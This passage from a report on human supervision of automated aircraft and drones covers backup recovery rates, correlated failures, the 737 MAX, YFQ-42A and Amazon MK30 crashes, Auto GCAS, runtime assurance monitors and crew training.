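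Some accidents are harder to classify. In 2021 a Transair cargo jet lost some power in one engine soon after leaving Honolulu, and it crashed because the pilots mixed up which engine was failing, according to FreightWaves' *Pilots’ mix-up of failing engine caused 2021 cargo jet crash off Hawaii*. Whether this was a failed recovery or an intervention accident depends on whether the jet would have crashed if the pilots had not touched the engines.

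Suppose a drone's automation fails once in 10,000 flight hours and its operators recover from 90% of the failures. Engineers then improve the automation so that it fails once in 100,000 hours, but the operators now see failures so rarely that they recover from only 50%. The table compares the two cases, assuming that interventions cause two accidents per million hours in each.

| Per million flight hours | Old automation | New automation |
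|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures the operator recovers from | 90 | 5 |
| Accidents from the other failures | 10 | 5 |
| Accidents caused by intervention | 2 | 2 |
| All accidents | 12 | 7 |

The new automation is ten times as reliable, but accidents from its failures only halve, and total accidents fall by only about 42%. It is still clearly better, so the drop in recovery is no reason to keep the old automation, but a company would be wrong to promise a tenfold improvement in safety.

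The operator's contribution shrinks much more. With the old automation, the operator prevents 90 accidents and causes two. With the new one, the operator prevents five and causes two. If interventions caused six accidents per million hours, the same operator would be extremely useful with the old automation and slightly harmful with the new. In general, a backup helps only if

failure rate × recovery rate > intervention accident rate

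The recovery rate can also fall without operators getting worse. Engineers may fix the common, well-understood failures first, and operators may handle those best. If that explains the whole drop in the example, operators would have recovered from 85 of the 90 failures engineers eliminated.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) describes a similar effect in a model of doctors who read breast X-rays with software that highlights suspicious features. The figures were invented but realistic, with 90% of cancers easy to spot and 10% difficult. The doctor and software together missed 18.9% of cancers. Making the software fail a tenth as often on the easy cases reduced this only to 18.7%, because doctors did almost as well on those cases when the software failed. The same improvement on the difficult cases reduced it to 17.1%.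 For aircraft, this suggests that engineers should work first on the failures that pilots cannot recover from, even if they are rare.

### When one problem defeats both

As with two people reviewing the same video, multiplying the failure rates of the software and the pilot is correct only if they fail independently. Strigini and colleagues give the general formula:

P(both fail) = P(software fails) × P(person fails) + covariance

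The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the person. It is negative if the situations that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other, which makes the pair safer than multiplication predicts.

In an invented example, a drone makes 10,000 automatic landings, 1,000 of them in fog that degrades both the software's sensors and the pilot's video:

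| | Landings | Software failures | Share the pilot misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 59 | | 30.9 |

If testers introduced faults at random across all landings, the pilot would miss 15% of them. Multiplying 59 failures by 15% gives about nine expected crashes, but there are 31. The pilot recovers from only 48% of the software's failures because most of them happen in fog. The recovery rate in the risk formula therefore has to come from the kinds of failure the automation has, in the conditions where they occur.

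Backups that don't involve people can have the same problem. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes models in which variation in operating conditions makes a system with backup components less reliable than it would be if the components failed independently. Choosing components with different weaknesses can avoid this, and could in theory make the system more reliable than it would be with independent failures.

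Remote pilots are especially likely to fail along with the software, because they often depend on the same sensors. For example, the pilot's map may show the same wrong altitude the software is using.

A physical fault can also leave both the automation and the crew with nothing useful to do. In August 2025, a Reaper's engine stopped on its first flight after an engine change, according to the U.S. Air Force. The aircraft tried twice to restart the engine automatically. The crew followed their checklist and tried twice more by hand, but the engine did not recover. The manual attempts added little because the fault was in the engine, not in the decision to restart it.

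Even a mediocre partner can be valuable if it catches hazards the other misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. Together they could miss anywhere from none to 20%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when a manufacturer assumes a high recovery rate. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, one of the two sensors on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar sensor error led to the crash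 of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people.

Boeing had rated mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating relied on pilots quickly recognising the problem, trimming the nose back up and, if it continued, following the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled. In effect, Boeing assumed that pilots would recover close to 100% of the time.

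The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator tests therefore measured how pilots responded to a simpler emergency.

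This was a correlated failure because one sensor both made the software act wrongly and gave the pilots several misleading indications of what was happening. The NTSB compares the effect to Air France Flight 447, whose crew also received a series of messages that did not lead them to the underlying fault.

Another crew recovered from the same sensor error on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut off electrical power to the stabiliser trim, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed. The procedure worked on this flight, but even this crew did not respond as promptly as Boeing had assumed. A safety assessment also requires an estimate of how often crews will succeed, and one success in three flights is too little evidence for that.

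Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, which FAA guidance allowed. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The NTSB recommended that manufacturers recheck every US-certified airliner for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts a failure could set off.

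### The YFQ-42A crash

Some failures leave so little time that the pilot's skill hardly matters. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new collaborative combat aircraft, crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and test flights resumed by 21 May.

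An autopilot needs these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If its figure for the centre of gravity is wrong, it may raise or lower the nose too much or too little, and its next correction will use the same figure. Near the ground, the aircraft may crash before anyone understands why it is handling strangely.

General Atomics' statement does not give the time between the first sign of trouble and the crash, or describe any attempt to intervene, so it does not rule out that a person could have saved the aircraft. But the way people control these jets makes a rescue unlikely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes an autopilot that handles the basics of flight and separate mission software that turns a person's broad directions into manoeuvres for the autopilot to fly. A fighter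 pilot who can only tell the drone where to go cannot correct how the autopilot moves its tail.

A test crew might have more direct controls, but they would still need enough time to use them. If the aircraft goes out of control in five seconds and a crew needs 12 seconds to notice, diagnose and act, the recovery rate is close to zero even if the crew never looks away. A person could help more before takeoff, by comparing the autopilot's figures for weight and balance with the fuel and equipment on board.

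A good backup would also be most valuable for new software. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the company's standard drone autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but the new fighter autopilot had flown only about 43. One crash in 43 flights suggests a failure rate of about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 0.1% to about 12%. This estimate is a rough guide to the version that crashed and provides little evidence about the corrected one. Forty-three flights are far too few to show that an autopilot no longer needs a backup.

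Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, said the crash supported the Air Force's policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That policy is reasonable for an aircraft with nobody on board, as long as it flies where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone. Testing in the desert probably protected people more than a remote pilot could have after takeoff.

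### Amazon's MK30 delivery drone

Official records on Amazon's MK30 describe several accidents in which a remote pilot watching a single drone could have done little. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s crashed minutes apart during tests at Pendleton, Oregon. The NTSB's probable cause for one crash, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. According to DroneDJ (2025), the drones' systems wrongly registered that they were on the ground and stopped the propellers about 200 feet up.

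An object dropped from 200 feet takes about three and a half seconds to land, ignoring air resistance. In that time, a remote pilot would have to notice that the propellers had stopped, override the software and get the propellers spinning fast enough to stop the fall. A pilot who relied on the altitude display might have seen the same wrong reading.

Accounts differ on why the reading was wrong. DroneDJ, citing Bloomberg, says that the update made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, more sensitive, and that rain then caused a false reading. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The Bloomberg story, carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), also reports that Amazon had removed a backup sensor from the design. Amazon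 has since said that the drone uses several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident. For this fault, a second sensor of a different type would be a much better backup than a person, because it could prevent the shutdown instead of responding to it.

People had more time to prevent the accidents at Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, when two MK30s hit the same crane. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reproduces the official timeline:

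| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30–8:00 | Construction workers put up the crane |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The record shows no mistake by the ground crew, because the crane was not yet up when they scanned. The weakness was the schedule, which had crews scan once in the morning and again around midday. An obstacle that appeared just after the first scan could go unnoticed for about five hours. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. Neither the human check nor the aircraft's own sensors prevented the collisions.

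The second collision was more preventable because that drone took off about seven minutes after the first one hit the crane. Suspending departures as soon as the first drone stopped reporting normally would have prevented it, even if the operator didn't know about the crane. The official account of the second collision does not include when Amazon's staff learned of the first, so it is unclear whether they missed a warning or never received one.

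The MK30 can also act as its own backup. If it meets an unexpected obstacle or several systems fail, it looks for a clear place and lands. FLYING reports that an MK30 did this in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after it clipped an internet cable and damaged its propellers. This function has also failed in a test. In February 2025, Amazon put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30, which led to a collision that caused substantial damage, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). A drone that can handle two obstacles separately may still fail when it meets both.

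### Accidents that people prevented

Accident records leave out most of the successes of human backups, so these crashes could make backups look nearly useless when they are not. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), makes this objection to plans for removing pilots. It criticises Uber for arguing that full autonomy would be the safest way to run air taxis because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths.

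*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the US pilots' union ALPA, attempts to count pilots' successes. It combines a finding that airline crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights with worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016, which show about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. That makes about 126,000 flights with an intervention per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there are roughly 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

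Most of these interventions probably did not prevent a crash. For example, a pilot who resets a faulty cabin system has intervened, but the aircraft would have landed safely anyway. If one intervention in 10,000 prevented an accident, pilots would have prevented about 16 accidents for each one to which their errors contributed. ALPA has an obvious interest in concluding that pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to, but that conclusion would be wrong only if the share of interventions that prevented an accident were far lower than one in 10,000.

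The calculation is weaker evidence about aircraft designed without pilots on board. Designers leave some malfunctions for airline pilots to handle because the pilots are there, but software might be able to handle many of these malfunctions. Remote pilots also have less information than airline crews and may face delays in the link to the aircraft.

The same caution applies to individual rescues. In January 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 at about 16,000 feet, and the crew landed safely. The president of the pilots' union ALPA said the accident showed the importance of having two pilots for emergencies "that no computer system could anticipate or handle" (ALPA, 2025). The crew did well, but software could carry out part of the response. Some proposals for airliners with smaller crews assume that the aircraft will start an emergency descent by itself if the cabin loses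 pressure. Working out what else has broken and deciding what to do about it are probably harder to automate.

People also contribute to safety before anything fails. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the height and route of the published arrival procedure. Some of the other flights may have been avoiding storms or making room for other aircraft. The data do not show how often these changes improved safety, but engineers who automated only the published procedure would leave out whatever pilots and controllers did on the other 87.6%.

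### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on simulator experiments, interviews, a survey of pilots and earlier research. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

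The second pilot is a backup for the first. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. The study found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as a colleague can. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes or so, but they would often notice a problem much later than a second pilot would.

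The second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport and corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the study found no replacement for this general check.

A sleeping pilot is not available immediately, either. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the emergency and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

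The engine-fire test was more favorable to the idea, as crews did just as well after an interrupted rest period as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot.

"Cannot be demonstrated" does not mean that flying with one pilot is less safe. A future cockpit could compensate for the missing pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA says it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend the change. The study also compares one alert pilot with two, so it does not show what would happen with none. Its findings matter for drones mainly because they identify jobs that a second person does even when the automation is working.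 The Air Force already lets a single pilot control a Reaper in cruise, but a mistake there does not endanger passengers.

### What data would show whether a backup helps?

An operator would need to compare the same aircraft with and without human intervention:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Failures per flight hour, by type and conditions | Flight logs, including failures that caused no harm |
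| Recovery rate for each type | Surprise failures in a simulator, with realistic alerts, link delay and workload |
| Recovery without a person | The same failures, with only the automatic response |
| Accidents that people cause or prevent | Simulator replays of real interventions, with the person's input removed |

The replays are especially useful because they test what would have happened without the intervention. If the aircraft lands safely in the replay, the intervention was unnecessary, and if it crashes, the person probably saved it. Investigators already re-create accidents in simulators and could do the same for flights that ended well. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* describes a related project in which researchers from NASA and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University studied simulator videos to identify what pilots did well.

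Recovery rates can be estimated with a fairly small experiment. If 30 crews each face one surprise failure and 27 recover, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. That would rule out a recovery rate of 50% but could not distinguish 80% from 95%. Each crew should face only one such failure, because afterward they will be watching for the next.

Accidents caused by intervention are much harder to measure directly. To show with 95% confidence that they happen less than twice per million flight hours, an operator would need about 1.5 million hours without one. A large, established fleet could collect that much data, but the operator of a new aircraft would have to rely on replays and counts of unnecessary interventions.

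The cost of each kind of mistake matters too. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes comparing a person and a machine by how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what each mistake costs and how common failures are. Suppose a $15 million drone has a serious fault on one flight in 10,000. A pilot misses 10% of these faults and raises a false alarm on one flight in 5,000. Software misses 30% but raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000.

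If a false alarm leads to a $10,000 diversion, the expected cost per flight is about $152 with the pilot and $450 with the software. If it leads to an engine shutdown that destroys the drone, the expected cost is about $3,150 with the pilot and $600 with the software. The pilot is better at catching faults in both cases, but is the better choice only if responding to a false alarm costs little.

The operator should repeat these measurements after any major software update, because the update may change which failures remain and how pilots respond to them.

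## Which designs and training make supervision work better?

The best-supported designs, such as the system that pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, do not depend on a fast human reaction. Matched controls, better alerts and surprise drills also address known causes of crashes, but most of the evidence for them comes from accident reports and small experiments. Nearly every remedy has drawbacks, and some can create new confusion.

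### Matching controls at a transfer

A control station can deal with a mismatched lever before the aircraft responds to it. The table shows how three designs might have changed the Kanoya crash, in which the Reaper's engine dropped from full power to idle when the link came back.

| Design | Likely effect at Kanoya | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the transfer until the settings agree | The software would have kept flying at full power | Can lock a crew out in an emergency unless they can override it |
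| Move the receiving lever to match | Motors would have pushed the throttle to full power while the uplink was down | Needs a working downlink to report the engine setting |
| Hold the current setting until the pilot moves the lever through it | The engine would have stayed at full power until the pilot pushed the throttle forward | A pilot who wants to cut power quickly gets no response at first |

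Boeing airliners already use motors in this way, so their thrust levers move when the automatic throttle changes power.

The National Transportation Safety Board could not assess the block that designers proposed after the Nogales crash, because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the details. In 2012, Concannon and Worrells surveyed 39 of the agency's drone crew members and contractors. They report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that General Atomics changed its software and hardware to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and 34 of the 39 agreed that their aircraft had such safeguards.

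This is weak evidence that the problem went away. Concannon worked for General Atomics, and the respondents were judging their own organisations. It is also unclear from the study whether the changes included the proposed block. Most crew members had probably never tried a transfer with the levers in the wrong positions, so they could not know from experience what would happen. The Air Force's older Predators evidently had no effective block in March 2016, when a crew moved control to a console with its throttle at idle.

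Designers can also make the mistake easier to reverse. The Board wanted a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link, and 32 of the 39 respondents said this was now possible on their aircraft.

### Alerts that identify the problem

Crews can miss a silent gauge, as at Kandahar, or hear an alarm and not know what it means, as at Nogales. One of the Nogales station's displays also highlighted several warnings at once, in no order of importance. The Board asked for alerts to be ordered by urgency, as they normally are in crewed cockpits, where red warnings require immediate action and amber cautions require attention soon.

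By 2012, according to Concannon and Worrells, 28 of 39 crew members thought the visual alerts for critical faults were adequate, and 24 thought the audible alerts were. More than half disagreed that modern human factors engineering had shaped their controls.

A distinct sound for each serious fault saves the crew a step of diagnosis. But Roy Patterson, who studied cockpit warnings in the early 1980s, found that listeners quickly learned about half a dozen sounds and were slower to learn more. Every added sound also brings more false alarms. A station with 50 possible faults therefore needs to keep distinct sounds for the few that can destroy the aircraft within minutes, and use speech or text for the rest.

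An alert can also show crews what the automation will do next. At Kanoya, a message such as "Engine will go to idle when link returns" would have given the crew the fact they were missing. But crews may miss a line of text. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported a study of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely but often failed to notice when the automation changed mode, although the cockpit displayed the change. A message about an imminent loss of power probably needs a sound as well.

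### Vibration as a warning

Remote pilots cannot feel their aircraft move and have a lot to look at, so some engineers want to warn them by touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 students and research staff. In the drone trials, up to three aircraft closed in from any of 14 positions around the participant's drone. Vibrations on the back indicated the direction of each threat, and vibrations on the front indicated whether it was above or below.

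Participants rated their situation awareness at about 16 on average with camera views alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. Their workload ratings did not change significantly. They rated their understanding of the situation significantly higher than with cameras alone only when they had both the cameras and the vest.

These ratings do not show that the vest helped anyone detect a hazard. A tone announced every encounter, so participants did not have to notice the problem themselves. They also had unlimited time to report the number, positions and order of the threats, and the study does not give the accuracy of those reports. The awareness score adds participants' ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation felt. Someone who received three simple buzzes and saw no video could score highly because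 the task felt easy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which this scale tracked confidence more closely than accurate knowledge.

A vest also warns only of hazards that the software has detected. It could help a pilot who is busy looking at something else, but it would have given no warning before the first Tolleson crane collision, because the drone's sensors did not prevent the crash. A more useful test would last several hours, include a few unannounced threats, and count how many of them the pilots detected in time.

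### Showing the software's reasoning

People often follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort. One remedy is to show them the reasons for the software's recommendation and how certain the recommendation is. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 60 young adults who directed simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions.

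Each participant used three versions of the display. The first showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. With more information, participants more often accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, and did not take longer or report a higher workload. A 2024 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues likewise found that this kind of transparency tends to help without adding workload.

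Mercado's third display added predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The participants were not military operators, and they chose between two plans with the relevant facts on screen. A pilot with four seconds to prevent a stall has no time to read explanations. Transparency therefore helps more with bad plans than with sudden failures, and it works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. A display that shows "90% sure" for advice that is right 60% of the time will probably make automation bias worse.

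### Adaptive automation and playbooks

Supervisors have too little to do in cruise and too much in an emergency. Adaptive automation can take over tasks when the operator is busy and hand some back when the operator has been passive for too long.

Briefly returning a task to manual control can help people monitor the automation better afterward. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy showed this in 1996 with a version of the gauge-watching simulation described earlier. Participants detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes. The researchers then had some of them control the gauges manually for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had not had a manual period.

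Taking work away also helps if the timing is right. In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell measured brain activity and other physical signals while people performed a drone task, and used them to detect overload. Help given at those moments improved performance significantly more than help given at random times. It worked better still when the researchers set the threshold separately for each person, which suggests that a single setting would not suit all of a company's pilots.

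When an aircraft takes over a task because its pilot seems overloaded, it makes another mode change that the pilot did not request, and the pilot may lose track of which tasks are still theirs. The software can reduce this risk by proposing the change and waiting for approval, but an overloaded pilot then has one more message to answer.

A "playbook" leaves the decision with the operator. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman borrowed the idea from team sports, where a captain calls a named play and everyone knows roughly what to do. A drone operator might call "search" and mark an area. The software would then assign aircraft, routes and altitudes, and display the plan. The operator could accept the plan or change one part, such as keeping every aircraft north of a river, and the software would replan the rest.

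In 2005 Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple playbook in a game of capture the flag between teams of simulated robots. Players did better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand than when they had only one of these options, though their workload rose slightly. In another experiment, more flexible interfaces helped people controlling four robots but not those controlling eight. Plays shorten each interaction and so raise fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, but adjusting them still takes time. Plays also cover only situations that somebody foresaw, so operators need to keep practising direct control.

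### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The remedies so far try to help people respond better, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acts if they do not respond at all. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working fighter flies into the ground, usually because the pilot has lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated on something else. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

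The system compares the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. As long as that path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is nearly gone, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any time.

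A rough calculation shows how late this is. For a pull-up from a dive at speed *V* and angle *γ*, with *n* the load in g, the height lost is about

*V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1))

At 500 knots in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up uses about 225 metres of altitude. If the aircraft needs one second to roll and build up the force, it descends another 130 metres. The recovery therefore has to start about 355 metres above the ground, less than three seconds before the aircraft would otherwise hit it. A conscious pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so by then.

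The system is meant to act this late. Air Combat Command lists among the design requirements that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. If it intervened ten seconds before impact, it would interrupt ordinary low flying, and pilots would probably switch it off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Air Force and NASA crews flew 141 hours, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, to test the balance between preventing collisions and interrupting pilots.

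The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It reached the F-35 in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. The difference may only reflect when each was written.

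Calling something a "save" means judging what would have happened without Auto GCAS, but some cases leave little doubt. In May 2016 a trainee from an allied country blacked out during a hard turn in an F-16. As the jet dived, the instructor radioed the trainee to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. A louder alarm or a more attentive supervisor could not have helped, because the trainee was unconscious. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes the trainee later meeting the engineers who had tested the system.

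AFRL, the system's developer, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Researchers cannot confirm this from the saves alone. They would also need to count the equipped aircraft that still hit the ground.

Pilots' trust in the system seems to have grown with its record. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during its first year in service and found that most accepted it but kept a healthy scepticism. News of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware rather than the system's logic. The interviews also revealed a possible side effect of the pilot's display, where two chevrons close together as a recovery approaches. This cue could change how pilots fly near the ground. In a separate 2017 study, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that less experienced pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones but reported a greater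 potential for complacency. Both studies relied on what pilots said, so they do not show whether anyone flew less carefully.

The same approach suits drones because the computer is on board and needs no data link. NASA has flown a version on a small drone, with the software running on a smartphone. But an automatic pull-up requires speed and either a working engine or enough height. It would not have saved the Reaper at Kanoya, which was already stalling close to the runway, or the one whose engine stopped in Romania.

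### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version of this method, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft, while a simpler backup can do only a few safe things, such as stop and hover. A monitor repeatedly checks the aircraft's state and switches to the backup when it nears a safety boundary. Engineers then need to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which is far easier than proving that a neural network will never issue a dangerous command.

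The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches the boundary, because the backup needs room to act. The switching rule is to let the complex controller continue only if the backup could still keep the aircraft safe at the next check, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime. For a drone flying at its top speed *v* towards a forbidden area, the monitor should switch when the measured distance *d* satisfies

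*d* ≤ *v*²/2*a* + *vT* + *e*

where *a* is the backup's braking rate, *T* the time between checks and *e* the largest expected position error. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the drone can travel another ten metres before the next check. With a possible position error of five metres, the monitor should switch at 65 metres.

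The guarantee holds only if these assumptions are correct. If the drone is 20 metres closer to the boundary than its estimated position, it will begin braking 35 to 45 metres from the boundary and overshoot it by 5 to 15 metres. Icing or strong wind could also reduce the braking rate below the figure in the formula. A larger margin protects against both problems but puts more airspace off limits and causes more needless stops.

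Shared faults are a greater danger, as they are with human backups. Suppose a complex controller heads into a forbidden area on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such case in 1,000. The drone would enter the area once in a million flights if the two failures were independent, but the rate could be close to one in 1,000 if a false position reading caused both. A backup that used the YFQ-42A autopilot's wrong figures for weight and centre of gravity might have crashed the aircraft too. The monitor needs at least one source of information that the main controller does not use.

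The monitor can also switch controllers when nothing is wrong. A delivery drone that hovers in response may only arrive late, but a fighter that breaks off a manoeuvre during an attack could be in more danger. Designers also have to decide when to switch back. If the aircraft returns to the complex controller as soon as it re-enters the safe region, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so designers usually require a wider margin for the return.

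### Practice, crew training and failure drills

Automation can handle only the emergencies its designers anticipated, so crews still need to practise for the rest. The usual remedy for fading skill is regular hand-flying, which is worth keeping for pilots who may have to land by hand. But it mostly trains steering, and pilots seem to lose their mental skills sooner. They could practise those directly by working out the aircraft's position without a map, or by predicting what it would do if the link failed in the next minute.

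The National Transportation Safety Board found that the Nogales pilot's training syllabus mentioned emergency procedures, but neither it nor the training record specified which ones the pilot had practised. When the console froze, the pilot first telephoned an instructor. The Board recommended training to proficiency in emergencies and having a backup pilot within reach. In the 2012 survey, 30 of 39 crew members said their organisation had such training, and 26 said it required a backup pilot.

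Drills work less well when pilots know what is coming, because they practise the response without having to recognise that it is needed. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly rehearsed, including an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies came unexpectedly.

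Varied, unannounced drills can help pilots handle surprises. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots on the same control problems, one in a predictable order and the other with surprises and variations. The second group did better in a later surprise test. Exposing trainees to automation failures can also help. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that those who had met a few wrong recommendations in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly. They still did not check everything, and some followed wrong advice. Both experiments were small, and neither shows how long the benefit lasts.

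Surprise drills are still worthwhile because real failures give pilots so little practice. If an aircraft suffers a serious automation failure every 10,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 500 hours a year will meet one about every 20 years. Four drills a year would give that pilot 80 times as much practice. For Reaper crews, the drills should include a frozen console, a link that returns during a go-around and an engine that loses power just after the pilot switches off the automation. The main costs are simulator time and instructors.

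Airlines also train crews to share information and challenge each other. This training, called crew resource management, addresses failures such as the one in Africa, where the sensor operator noticed the slow climb but nobody checked the throttle. In 2006 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations of it. Participants generally liked the training, but its effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and there was too little evidence to say whether it reduced accidents. General advice to "communicate better" is probably less useful than a specific habit, such as having the second crew member read out the throttle position before every transfer.

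### European guidance on human-AI teaming

EASA has turned many of these ideas into design objectives. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers two broad levels of AI. At Level 1, software assists a person. Level 2, "human-AI teaming", has two forms. In *cooperation*, the software follows a fixed division of tasks and reports what it has done. In *collaboration*, the person and the software share their picture of the situation and can reassign tasks as it changes.

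According to the paper, a detailed explanation may improve understanding but takes attention, so designers should adjust explanations to the user's experience and the time available. The software should inform the user before an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, but in a time-critical situation the explanation can wait until afterwards. Designers should also allow time for a person to cross-check decisions that require validation, and make errors easy to detect and correct. When one channel is busy, the software should use another. It could speak to a pilot whose hands are occupied, or use a display or vibration when the radio is in use.

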